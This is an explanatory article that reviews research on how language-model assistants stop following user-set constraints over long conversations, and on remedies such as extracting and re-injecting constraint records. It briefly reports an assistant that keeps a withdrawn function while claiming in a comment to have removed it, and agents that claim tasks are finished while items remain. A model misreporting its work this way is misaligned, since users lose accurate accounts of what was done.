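# Extracting and Re-injecting Constraints to Stop Language Models Forgetting Requirements in Long Dialogues

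## How requirements get lost in a long dialogue, and the proposed remedy

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models (LLMs), programs that continue text, applied to conversation. People who use an assistant for longer pieces of work seldom state everything they want in the first message. They ask for a summary, then want it shorter, then rule out a topic, and they expect each condition to hold until they change it. After a while, assistants often stop meeting these conditions without any outward sign. One proposed remedy is to copy the conditions from the conversation into a separate list and include that list in the model's input each time it answers.

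A constraint is a condition that a user sets on the output or on how the model does the task, as distinct from the task itself. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical test: removing a constraint changes the range of acceptable behaviour but not the goal of the task. In the paper's example, a user wants an email telling Sarah that the user will be late, and wants to see every draft before anything is sent from now on. The task is to tell Sarah. The requirement to show drafts is a constraint, so it carries over to later emails until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends.

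### What the model receives at each turn

An LLM typically retains nothing between replies. OpenAI's developer guide describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless, so the application, or the provider's server on its behalf, has to supply the earlier messages every time. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for the Claude models, describes the same cycle, in which the input contains the conversation so far plus the new user message, and the reply becomes part of the next input. A system prompt, a block of standing instructions from the application's developer, usually precedes these messages.

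The model M generates the reply a = M(H ⊕ u) from the history H (the system prompt followed by the earlier turns) and the new message u, where ⊕ denotes concatenation. A rule that the user set in the first message is one line in H. The rule can stop working because the line has little effect on the reply, even though it is still in H, or because the line is no longer in H.

First, a model can drift away from its instructions as a dialogue goes on. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round, they used a test question to check whether one copy still followed its system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". Both LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted from the prompt within those eight rounds. The team also examined attention, the weights a model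 uses to combine information from earlier text as it produces each new token (a word or piece of a word). In one part of a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed nearly level within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They report that this drop correlates with the drift and hypothesize that it is a cause.

Xiang (2026) investigated the mechanism in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* by feeding models pairs of different prompts followed by the same continuation, then measuring how far apart the models' internal states remained as the continuation grew. In trained models from the open Pythia and Qwen families, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α lies between about 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, ten times as much intervening text leaves about a quarter of the difference.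 Dilution explains a good part of this, because if a model spread its attention evenly, a prompt of P tokens would get a share of P/(P + t), which falls as t grows. Raising the attention on the prompt removed or reversed the decay, which is stronger causal evidence than a correlation would be. But dilution would produce a smooth decline, and Li and colleagues saw plateaus and steps, so the account is probably incomplete.

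H also includes the model's own replies. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" in 2,973 finished conversations and had the model answer the last message again. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then changed one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, and in 63.7% of these at least one such change improved the outcome. They measured task success rather than obedience to standing rules, but a reply that breaks a rule probably can set a bad precedent in the same way. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) calls this kind of interference "attention pollution" and illustrates the general decline with a 200-word limit that the model follows in its first reply and breaks in its second.

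Requirements can also be lost when the text stating them is removed from the model's input. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text per request, which is a million tokens for several current Claude models. Chat interfaces may drop the oldest turns as new ones arrive, and many systems use compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary that may omit a constraint. When Wang and colleagues kept only the five most recent turns, none of the constraints from the start of the conversation remained. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises developers to write their own summarising instructions when the default summary drops something a later turn needs.

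This leads to two measurements, retention (whether a constraint is still in the text the model receives) and compliance (whether the output obeys it). A model can violate a constraint that is still in its input, so restoring a lost constraint to the text does not guarantee compliance.

### Kinds of constraint and kinds of failure

A format rule sets the form of the output, such as bullets, a word limit, or a language. A functional requirement sets what the output must contain or do, such as handling an empty list in a program or adding a risk note to a report whenever a price comes up. A prohibition forbids something. These kinds overlap ("never use bullet points" is both a format rule and a prohibition), but prohibitions need separate attention because models seem to stop following them sooner. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context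 LLM Agents*, found that one model's compliance with a no-bullets rule fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while its compliance with positive requirements stayed at 100%.

The obvious failure is to drop a constraint that still applies. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) measures this with persistence, the share of active constraints that a later reply obeys. The reverse failure is relapse, where the model keeps following a constraint the user has withdrawn. *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding assistant to define a function called `audit_log` in every solution, then later withdraws the request. Several turns later, the assistant still defines the function, sometimes while stating in a comment that it has removed it.

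A model can also apply a constraint outside its scope. *When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) distinguishes instructions that hold for the whole session, for the current turn, for the next few turns, or only while some condition is true. For example, "Skip the table just this once" suspends a rule for one reply, and a model that leaves out the table for the rest of the conversation has wrongly treated the rule as cancelled.

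Reducing one of these failures can worsen the other. A system that repeats every instruction the user ever gave will preserve the constraints that still apply, but also those that no longer do. A test that scores only the current constraints will count this as an improvement. Yang makes the same criticism of earlier metrics.

### SEQUOR: how far compliance falls

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured an average performance drop of 39% when users revealed a task bit by bit instead of all at once, but in that setting the model has to piece the task together. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that more directly measures how well models follow standing constraints. It has 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each, where a turn is a user message and its reply.

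An LLM extracted the constraints from a public log of a million conversations between real users and chatbots. Three judge models then filtered them, checking each constraint on 100 sample tasks. A constraint was kept if, in at least 70% of the tasks, it could sensibly apply, models did not satisfy it by default, and the judges agreed on whether a reply satisfied it. This left 1,446 constraints, including "Don't use any pronouns" and "All responses must be snarky". Canaverde and colleagues left out constraints on the content of an answer, so the benchmark covers format and style far better than functional requirements.

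The user turns are scripted. Each of 200 invented personas asks 50 questions suited to their day, and no question depends on an earlier answer. Each persona's questions are run under seven schedules of constraints, which makes 1,400 conversations. In the simplest schedule, one constraint arrives in the first message and holds throughout. In another, three arrive together. Two schedules start with one constraint and add another every 5 or 10 turns, up to three. Two more replace the old constraint every 5 or 10 turns, for example by telling the model to forget all earlier constraints and follow only the new one. The last mixes additions and replacements at random.

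An LLM judge, GPT-oss-120B, checks each reply against every constraint in force, and a turn counts as a success only if all of them pass. On replies written deliberately to obey or to violate a constraint, the judge recognised 98.8% of the violations but only 88.3% of the compliant replies. It is therefore too strict, and the effect grows with the number of constraints. If its errors were independent, a model that obeyed three constraints perfectly would pass about 69% of the time. Absolute scores with several constraints therefore understate how well a model complies, and it is safer to compare early and late turns with the same number of constraints in force.

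The table gives the fall in accuracy from the first turn to the fiftieth, in percentage points.

| Model | One constraint | Three from the start | Replaced every 10 turns | Added every 10 turns | Random mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 10.5 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 40.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.0 | 33.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 35.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 | 59.5 | 41.0 |
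| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.0 | 44.5 | 18.0 | 72.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 15.0 | 30.5 | 21.5 | 65.5 | 27.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4.5 | 16.5 | 9.3 | 40.5 | 16.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 40.0 | 54.5 | 19.0 | 78.5 | 30.5 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 34.5 | 23.5 | 35.5 | 67.5 | 32.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 34.0 | 54.0 | 14.5 | 81.0 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5 | 28.5 | 23.0 | 71.5 | 34.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 54.5 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 93.5 | 48.0 |
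| Average | 26.1 | 37.5 | 22.7 | 65.4 | 27.2 |

With one constraint, models lose 26 points on average, but the loss varies widely and model size doesn't predict it well. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model loses 12.5 points, while the much larger Gemma3-27B loses 40. However, a model that starts with a low score has fewer points to lose.

The 65-point loss in the adding schedule is overstated because it compares a first turn with one constraint to a last turn with three. The turns in between allow a better comparison. For the first ten turns, accuracy is lowest in the schedule that has three constraints from the start. Each new constraint in the adding schedules then visibly lowers accuracy, and once the third is in force (turn 11 or turn 21), accuracy falls below that of the schedule that started with three. Adding constraints one at a time therefore seems to do harm in itself, since both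 groups now have three constraints and the newest one in the adding schedules is more recent.

When a new constraint replaces an old one, average accuracy returns to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. Models can therefore still follow a recently stated rule late in a long conversation, which is the best reason in these data to expect that restating an old rule would help. The recovery is short-lived, however, and accuracy often falls faster after a replacement than it did at the start.

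Most of this loss comes from fading rather than truncation. Conversations with one constraint average 41,000 tokens, and most of the models have context windows of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. GPT-oss-120B's conversations were much longer, averaging 95,000 tokens and varying widely, so truncation may account for part of its decline. In the random mixture, every live constraint appears within the last 15 turns, but accuracy still drops by 27 points on average. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-235B stayed above 70% throughout that schedule.

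The benchmark has two limitations. It tests ten open-weight models and one light commercial model, so it omits the strongest systems of late 2026. It also passes any reply that obeys the constraints currently in force, so it doesn't detect when a model returns to following an old rule unless that rule conflicts with the new one.

### The precedent in booking systems

Keeping a separate record of what the user wants predates LLM assistants. Designers of conversational systems for booking hotels or restaurants called it dialogue state tracking. They fixed a set of slots in advance, such as area, price range and number of nights, and the system predicted a value for each slot after every user message. If the user first asked for somewhere cheap and then for somewhere moderately priced, the second value overwrote the first. When the slots were full, the system searched a database for a match.

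As Varshney and Yadav point out, that approach depends on a fixed inventory of slots, which a chat assistant doesn't have. Nobody can list beforehand every condition that people will set on a piece of writing or code. Withdrawing a formatting rule is also harder than emptying an "area" slot, because the history is still full of replies that follow the rule. Zhu also distinguishes values to fill in from obligations whose effect on behaviour one can measure. A booking system puts the tracked value into a database query, which returns only matching hotels. A constraint record is added to an LLM's input as more text, and the model may not follow it even when every entry is right.

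### Five steps, and what can go wrong at each

The proposed systems differ in detail, but most of them carry out some version of five steps: extract, store, update, re-inject and check.

Extraction finds the constraints in the history and lists each one separately. In an example that Canaverde and colleagues gave their extraction model, a user wants a formal, 300-word email to a boss about too many meetings. The email is the task, and the formal tone and length are constraints. An extractor can miss a constraint that the user only hinted at, or mistake part of the task for a constraint. Varshney and Yadav asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, without special training, to keep its own record of the constraints, and its record matched the correct one 0.3% of the time. The model left out constraints, confused one type with another, invented some from the subject matter and never listed a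 withdrawn one.

A stored entry needs to contain more than the rule itself. Yang's entries hold the wording, who set the constraint and in which turn, its scope, its current status, and which later instruction changed that status. Zhu attaches a checker, a program that decides whether an output satisfies the constraint. The entry should keep the exact wording, because if "at most 80 words" is recorded as "keep it short", no later step can recover the number.

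Updating keeps the record in line with the user's changes. When a user withdraws a constraint, Zhu's system leaves a tombstone, an entry showing that the constraint once applied but no longer does. Yang's data generator checks for typical updating errors after every change: two contradictory entries both marked active, a temporary exception recorded as a permanent revocation, or an instruction that remains active after it should have expired. An updating error can be worse than having no record, because the system will keep restating the wrong rule.

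Re-injection then adds the text of the record, R, to the input, so the reply becomes a = M(H ⊕ R ⊕ u). A designer has to choose where R goes and what it contains. A long list uses tokens at every turn and may weaken the effect of each item. Findings differ on whether R should mention withdrawn rules. Zhu found that a one-sentence note about the withdrawal reduced relapse, while Varshney and Yadav found that listing withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading increased it.

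In the last step, the system checks the reply before the user sees it and generates another if the check fails. A few lines of code can count words, but checking tone, or whether a text "mentions" something, requires a judge model, and SEQUOR's judge rejected more than a tenth of compliant replies. A faulty checker makes the system rewrite good answers or let bad ones through.

Errors accumulate along the chain. Suppose the system finds a constraint 95% of the time, keeps its entry correct in 95% of those cases, delivers the entry to the model in 95% of those, and the model then obeys in 95% of those. The chain as a whole works about 81% of the time. (Actual compliance could be higher, because the user's original sentence usually remains in the history and may still have some effect.)

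### A worked dialogue

An invented eight-turn conversation, in which a shop owner is writing web copy, illustrates the steps. It follows the pattern of the example that opens Varshney and Yadav's paper. The table lists only the user's four turns.

| Turn | What the user does | Constraint record afterwards | Text placed before the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a description of a desk lamp in bullets, at most 80 words, with no mention of price | C1 bullets: live. C2 at most 80 words: live. C3 no mention of price: live. Scope of each: product descriptions | For product descriptions: use bullets; write at most 80 words; do not mention price |
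| 3 | Says the bullets can go | C1: tombstone, withdrawn at turn 3. C2 and C3: live | For product descriptions: write at most 80 words; do not mention price |
| 5 | Asks what couriers usually charge for a small parcel | No change | Nothing, because no live constraint covers the question |
| 7 | Asks for a description of the matching floor lamp | No change | For product descriptions: write at most 80 words; do not mention price |

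The scope of C3 was a guess, because the user never said "for product descriptions". An extractor that marked C3 as valid for the whole session would put "do not mention price" in front of a question about courier prices, making the reply at turn 6 useless. Limiting C3 to product descriptions is also risky, because the system has to recognise at turn 7 that the user has come back to them. If it does not, the model gets no reminder at a point when the digression has pushed the original instruction further back.

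Turn 3 is ambiguous too. "The bullets can go" might mean that the user now wants prose, or only that bullets are optional. The record above takes the weaker reading and writes a tombstone, so the re-injected constraints neither require nor forbid bullets. But the history still contains the bulleted reply from turn 2, which the model may imitate at turn 8. Zhu's tombstones can include a positive replacement, here perhaps "write in continuous prose". That would probably make relapse less likely, but it would add a rule the user did not quite set.

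At turn 8, the checker counts the words and searches for amounts of money. It sends a 91-word draft back for another attempt. A draft that calls the lamp "affordable" is harder to judge, because it arguably mentions the price without giving an amount.

Suppose the reply at turn 8 states what the lamp costs, and the checker misses it. The extractor may never have found the prohibition, or an update may have deleted it along with the bullets. The entry may have been correct but left out of the input because the system misclassified turn 7 as part of the digression. Or the model may have received the entry and failed to follow it. All four causes produce the same bad reply, but better extraction would fix only the first, and no improvement to the record would fix the last. Experimenters can isolate the last cause by supplying an oracle record, a constraint record they have prepared themselves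 and know to be correct, and counting the violations that remain.

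## Repeating instructions without extracting them

Before building a constraint record, a developer can try the simpler method of sending the earlier instructions again word for word. This skips extraction, storage and updating, leaving only re-injection. It can't miss or misread a constraint, because it doesn't involve separating constraints from other text. If repetition recovered most of the lost compliance, a system that extracts constraints first would be hard to justify.

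Researchers first tried repetition on system prompts. When Li and colleagues measured drift in 2024, they tested repeating the system prompt before each user message as one remedy. They report that their own method, split-softmax, gave a better trade-off between following the prompt and general performance. Split-softmax increases the model's attention to the system prompt during generation, so it requires access to the model's internals, which a developer who uses a commercial model through an API doesn't have. Repeating the prompt requires no such access. But system prompts are easier to repeat than user requirements, because the developer wrote the prompt, knows where it is, and normally leaves it unchanged during the conversation. A user's requirements arrive over several messages, mixed with everything else the user says.

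### Recap and snowball

Laban and colleagues tested repeating instructions when requirements arrive in pieces. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, covering six kinds of task from Python functions to summaries, and split each into "shards", short statements that together carry the same information. In one school arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready, and later shards give the rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers before the shard about melting arrives will get 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours instead of the correct 60 ÷ (20 − 8) = 5.

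GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per message. A program scored each attempted answer, and the conversation ended when an answer was right or the shards ran out. The team ran each of 15 models ten times on each instruction. Scores fell by an average of 39% relative to what each model scored when it received the whole instruction at once. Models that received all the shards as a bulleted list in one message kept 95% of their original score on average, so cutting up the instruction did little harm in itself. The drop came from spreading the shards over several messages, and in a follow-up test with two models, two messages were enough to cause it.

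Models also became erratic. Their best runs got only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues attribute this partly to models that attempted a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer even after the user had supplied the missing facts. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to the middle ones.

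The team then tested two fixes on four of the tasks with two models. In the recap, the conversation runs as before but ends with an extra user message that restates every shard. In the snowball, each user message adds one new shard and restates all the earlier ones.

| Model | Whole instruction at once | Shards in one message | One shard per message | With final recap | With snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
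| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

The recap recovered 44% of the lost score for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. The snowball recovered 31% and 18%. (Laban and colleagues put the snowball's gain at 15–20%, which fits GPT-4o but understates the result for the smaller model.)

GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5 with the recap, 18 points below the 84.4 it scored when it received only the list of shards. For GPT-4o, the gap was 14 points. Truncation and distance cannot explain these gaps, because the recap message contains the same information as the single-message version and is the most recent text in the input. The loss must come from the conversation before the recap, most likely from the model's own earlier answers.

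That result seems to conflict with *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, where blanking out the earlier replies barely raised scores. The two results are compatible if a model needs both a single statement of the requirements and a history free of wrong answers. Blanking the replies leaves the requirements scattered, while a recap gathers them but leaves the wrong answers in place. This is only a guess, because the two experiments used different conversations.

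A final recap is also unrealistic in live use, as Laban and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody knows which message will be the last. An application could instead restate everything in each message, but that is the snowball method, which did worse. The reason is not obvious, since the snowball's last message also contains every shard. The recap gives the model an extra attempt after it has all the information, which may account for some of the difference. The snowball may also lead the model to answer early, because each message looks like a complete request.

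They advise users whose conversations have gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything said so far, then start a new conversation with the result. In effect, the user has the model extract the requirements, then discards the history.

The models had to piece a task together, so these scores don't measure whether a model still follows a rule such as "at most 80 words" ten replies later. The two models in the repair experiment are also old, although the next study found a drop of similar size in newer ones.

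### Rewriting the conversation as one request

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) both gather the requirements and remove the history. A second model, the mediator, reads the whole transcript and writes a single complete request in the user's voice. The assistant receives only that request. If C is the conversation and E is a set of rewriting rules, the mediator M produces Û = M(C | E), and the assistant A replies with A(Û).

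Another model writes the rules by comparing failed conversations with complete requests that succeeded on the same task, using five examples per task, and generalizing from the differences. Under one rule, the mediator collects every number and relationship the user supplied and ignores the assistant's replies.

On the same four tasks, the mediator raised GPT-4o-mini's average score from 53.6 to 73.9, compared with 86.9 when the model received the whole instruction in a single message. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking rose from 60.8 to 81.9, compared with 94.7. GPT-5.2 rose from 48.5 to 72.6, compared with 91.1, the average of its four single-message scores (the paper prints 92.7). The mediator therefore recovered 57% to 62% of the gap between the original and single-message scores, more than either repetition method. Every model gained the most, at least 40 points, on a task that required it to issue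 commands to other software.

Liu and colleagues explain the gain by splitting a model's job into two factors:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

Here R is the reply, I is what the user wants, and the sum runs over everything the user might want. The first factor is how well the model carries out a known request, and the second is how well it works out the request from the conversation. The paper argues that models are good at the first but poor at the second because users leave things out, and that a larger model can't recover information missing from the conversation.

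In this benchmark, however, the user has revealed every shard by the end of the conversation unless the model has already succeeded, and the mediator works from the same transcript. A simpler explanation is that the assistant no longer sees its own wrong answers. Liu and colleagues could have tested this by giving the assistant only an unedited list of the user's messages. In the closest comparison, from the earlier study, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 with all the shards in one message, about ten points above the mediator's result. The comparison is loose, because Liu and colleagues put the shards into a more logical order, removed some test items, and gave the mediator the simulated user's rewordings instead of the clean shards. But it suggests that deleting the assistant's replies might achieve much of what the mediator does.

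In real conversations that shortcut would often fail. People refer to what the assistant wrote ("make the second one shorter"), and a list of user messages doesn't show what "the second one" was. A mediator can fill that in, but the assistant never sees the original messages, so it can't recover a constraint that the mediator drops. GPT-4o-mini still scores 13 points below its single-message score, a rough measure of how much the mediator loses or distorts.

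Two other baselines did little for GPT-4o-mini. Summarising the conversation gave 54.7, barely above the 53.6 without help. Mem0, a memory tool that stores facts about the user and retrieves them later, gave 56.5, closing less than a tenth of the gap. Mem0 is built for long-term recall of personal details and preferences, so this isn't a test of a constraint record, but it shows that storing and retrieving the right kind of information may achieve little if the model still has to work out how the pieces fit together.

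### Which instructions fade, and when to repeat them

A developer who repeats instructions selectively has to choose which ones to repeat and how often. Gamage's study is the most detailed attempt to measure both. It covers 12 models and 4,416 trials. In each trial, a model helps debug a web application in a scripted session. Early on, the user has the model read a policy file with eight rules, three requirements and five prohibitions. The user then keeps asking it to continue. At the 5th, 10th, 13th, 16th, 20th or 25th exchange, the user requests a detailed report on the incident, and a program checks the report against all eight rules.

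The table shows the percentage of reports that obeyed each rule at the 5th and 25th exchanges in the plain version of the session, for the four models with rule-by-rule results.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End with a fixed marker | 100 → 100 | 43 → 87 | 47 → 33 | 100 → 100 |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
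| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 77 → 63 | 60 → 10 | 100 → 100 |
| No headers | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
| Never use "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

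The table shows that models return to bullet points and that one of them also returns to code blocks. This is narrower than Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay and requirements persist. The other prohibitions mostly hold, and Gemma obeys every rule. Requirements aren't always followed either, since Qwen usually omits the closing marker from the start. The bullet rule may be harder to follow because a request for a clear, detailed technical summary encourages bullets, while a ban on "however" is easy to obey. The numbers are also less precise than the total of 4,416 suggests. Each figure rests on about 30 trials, and those trials are probably nearly identical because the script is fixed and the models' randomness is set to zero.

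The effect of depth varied widely among the models without rule-by-rule results. Llama 3.3 70B broke at least one rule in 3% of plain trials at the 5th exchange and in 47% at the 25th. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 10% to a peak of 33%, then fell to 3% by the 25th exchange. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule every time at every depth.

Gamage attributes the decay to diluted attention, which eventually leaves the policy file too weak to override the model's default behavior. Gamage also discusses a rival explanation, that the model copies its own earlier replies. Each reply that begins with "STATUS:" is an example for the next one, but a reply without bullets contains nothing conspicuous to copy. Once the model has used bullets, it also has an example of breaking the rule.

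Gamage objects that self-copying, the rival explanation, should make compliance with the requirements high from early on, and Nemotron's wasn't. But Nemotron's scores on all three requirements rose steeply between the 5th and 25th exchanges, which fits self-copying but not fading attention. Gamage concedes that the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Separating them would require late-stage tests on a history in which every earlier reply had obeyed every rule.

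Two other versions of the session make it harder to accept the simplest attention account, that added length alone dilutes the rules. In one, Gamage added 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools to the input, roughly 10,000 extra tokens. In the other, run on two models, the descriptions were at least as long but had no cloud-computing content. On that account, these neutral descriptions should have done as much damage as the real ones, but they did no measurable harm in Llama 3.3 70B and accounted for 38% of the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither model is among the three whose bullet rule decayed in the table, so the cause of that decay remains open.

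The abstract states that restating the rules in time restores compliance, but Gamage did not test this. The recommended intervals come from the points on the decay curves where compliance with the bullet rule falls below 50%. This happens at 10.6 exchanges for Mistral Large 3 (95% interval 5.0 to 16.7) and 7.1 for Qwen 3.5, so Gamage recommends restating the rules at least every 10 and 7 exchanges, respectively.

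That threshold is lenient, because by then half the replies already break the rule. It also depends on what else the input contains, and the figure for Qwen matches the plain sessions. With the tool descriptions loaded, Qwen obeyed the bullet rule in only 10% of trials at the 5th exchange, so on that measure even the first reminder would come too late if reminders were sent every seven exchanges. Gamage found that the number of tokens predicted failure and the number of exchanges did not, which suggests scheduling reminders by token count.

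### Reminders triggered by events

A system can repeat instructions when it sees signs that the model is about to go wrong, rather than on a fixed schedule. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes this approach in OpenDev, an open-source program that lets a model edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. The system prompt tells the model, for example, to run the tests after every edit and to finish all tasks before stopping. Bui observed that after 15 or more actions, the model would silently stop following these instructions.

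Repeating the whole system prompt every few turns would spend tokens on instructions the model doesn't need at that moment. OpenDev instead runs eight checks after each round of actions, before the next call to the model. They look for:

- a failed action that the model hasn't retried
- five or more file reads in a row
- a second attempt at something the user has refused
- a claim to have finished while items remain on the to-do list
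- further work after every item is done
- an approved plan that the model hasn't started on
- results from a helper agent that the model hasn't used
- an empty closing message

When a check fires, the program inserts a short reminder written for that case. For example, if the model reports that the task is finished while one item is still outstanding, the reminder names that item. The program has six separate templates for failed actions, because Bui found that specific advice such as "read the file again" worked better than "try again".

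The reminders arrive as user messages, although the user didn't write them. Bui reasons that after 40 turns another system message blends into the background, while a user message looks like something that has just happened and needs a response. (OpenDev's separate error-recovery routine sends its guidance as a system message.) The program sends the to-do reminder at most twice, the error reminder at most three times, and some others only once. Without these limits, some reminders fired on every round and the model got stuck responding to them. Bui warns that the model learns to ignore a reminder that appears on every turn, which is a direct objection to the snowball.

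The published evidence for this design is thin and is best read as one engineer's experience with one program. Bui reports "noticeably higher compliance" for user messages and says that reminders resolved each type of failure, but gives no compliance rates, number of sessions or comparison without reminders.

OpenDev's approach would also be difficult to transfer to constraints that users set in conversation. Its checks work because the program can detect the relevant facts, such as an unfinished to-do list. A shop owner's request not to mention price isn't tied to any such event. To remind the model at the right moment, a program would have to detect that the next reply is a product description and have a list of the rules that apply to product descriptions.

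### What the repeated text has to contain

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of the missing measurements, though for a different behaviour. It tests whether a model keeps its usual assistant manner over long coding sessions. A model asked for its favourite programming language in a fresh chat may say it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it may simply answer "Python". A judge model scores such replies from 0 (the usual manner has gone) to 3 (fully intact). The sessions are real ones donated by 29 people, and the researchers insert test questions into copies to avoid disturbing the originals.

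One experiment on Claude Sonnet 5 tested different reminders, measuring their effects immediately and up to about 100 assistant messages later. One reminder restated the session's original goal word for word and asked the model to keep working towards it. Its effect faded towards the score of a control with no reminder. Another, called the anchor, told the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and included a short formatting example. Its effect stayed near the top of the scale throughout. Inserting either text again every 30 messages made little difference. This comparison is the only real test of timing in any of these studies.

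On a subset of ten sessions, the control averaged 1.54 and the anchor averaged 2.91. Repeating the relevant instruction in plain words, once before the session and again just before the question, scored 2.99.

The goal reminder, whose effect faded, repeated the wrong text. The goal of a coding session includes nothing about whether the model should profess a favourite language, so the result doesn't show that repetition fails. Repeating the right sentence worked almost perfectly, although the second copy always came right before the question, where a reminder should be strongest. Irrelevant reminders also helped a little. Those with the same structure as the anchor but about note headings, unit conversions or numbered-list summaries scored 1.90, 2.00 and 2.16, so some of the benefit of any reminder seems to come from the interruption itself.

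The results were different for format rules. Ding and colleagues ended long sessions by asking for output in a strict format, such as a table with exact headings, and checked it with a program instead of a judge. The model got 82% right without a reminder, 95% immediately after the anchor, and 97% after the unit-conversion text, although neither text mentioned these formats. About 100 messages later, the figures had fallen to 85% and 82%, so the benefit was largely gone. Similarly, accuracy in SEQUOR recovered when the user stated a new rule and soon fell again.

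They also compared placing the reminder in user messages with placing it in the system prompt. On four Claude models, the anchor scored between 2.77 and 3.00 as user messages, and the same identity reminder scored between 2.50 and 2.85 in the system prompt. Each model scored 0.15 to 0.43 points higher with the user messages, which agrees with Bui's impression. Part of that difference may come from the formatting example, which the system-prompt version seems to have lacked. The scores also need some caution because judge models from different companies gave different ratings of how much the assistant's manner had drifted, and the average ratings from some showed no drift.

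### Superseded instructions and growing length

None of these experiments included a requirement that the user later changed. The shards of an instruction never contradict one another, because together they must make up the original. Gamage's policy file includes a rule that no later instruction may override it. Bui's templates and Ding and colleagues' reminders are fixed texts. The scores therefore come from the conditions most favourable to repetition.

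In the shop owner's conversation from the previous section, the owner first asks for bullets and later says they can go. At the request for the second lamp, a snowball would restate both messages, along with the question about courier prices that the model has already answered. A capable model could work out from the order that the later message overrides the earlier one, but it could have done that from the original history too. Meanwhile, each repetition puts the withdrawn request for bullets back among the most recent text in the input.

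Length is the other problem. If every user message has m tokens and each new one restates all the earlier ones, the user's side of the history after n messages contains

m + 2m + … + nm = m · n(n + 1)/2

tokens. With 50 messages of 40 tokens, that is 51,000 tokens instead of 2,000. An application can avoid most of this by deleting the old repeats and keeping only the latest, so that the block grows in proportion to the number of messages. Even then it contains everything the user has ever typed, and a pasted document counts as a message like any other. The three or four lines that still matter become a smaller part of the reminder as the conversation goes on.

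An application could repeat only the messages that contain requirements the user hasn't withdrawn. To do so, it would have to identify which messages contain requirements and track which requirements still apply. Plain repetition was meant to avoid these extraction and updating steps.

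## Recognising standing instructions in chat: Rhea and GraphIF

*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* distinguishes standing instructions, which also govern later replies, from one-off instructions, which govern only the current task. Its example of a standing instruction is "Keep all future answers under 200 words". Its example of a one-off instruction is "Summarize this article in 200 words", which sets much the same limit for a single reply.

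A program that recognises a standing instruction must still determine when it applies. In the dataset from *Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions* (2023), a user profile holds about ten standing instructions, such as a preferred airline, but on average only two are relevant to a given request. The program is given that profile, whereas in a chat it has to find the instructions itself, mostly from wording such as "always" or "from now on". Users often leave that wording out, as the shop owner did.

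### How Rhea sorts messages

*Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps standing instructions apart from the rest of the conversation. The system first uses keyword rules to check each message for phrases such as "all future responses must". If no rule matches, the message goes to Qwen3-0.6B, a language model small enough to add little delay, which answers YES or NO to whether it is a "global instruction". The prompt defines this as a directive that affects all subsequent responses and includes a few examples, such as "Every answer should end with a joke" (YES) and "Can you translate this into French?" (NO).

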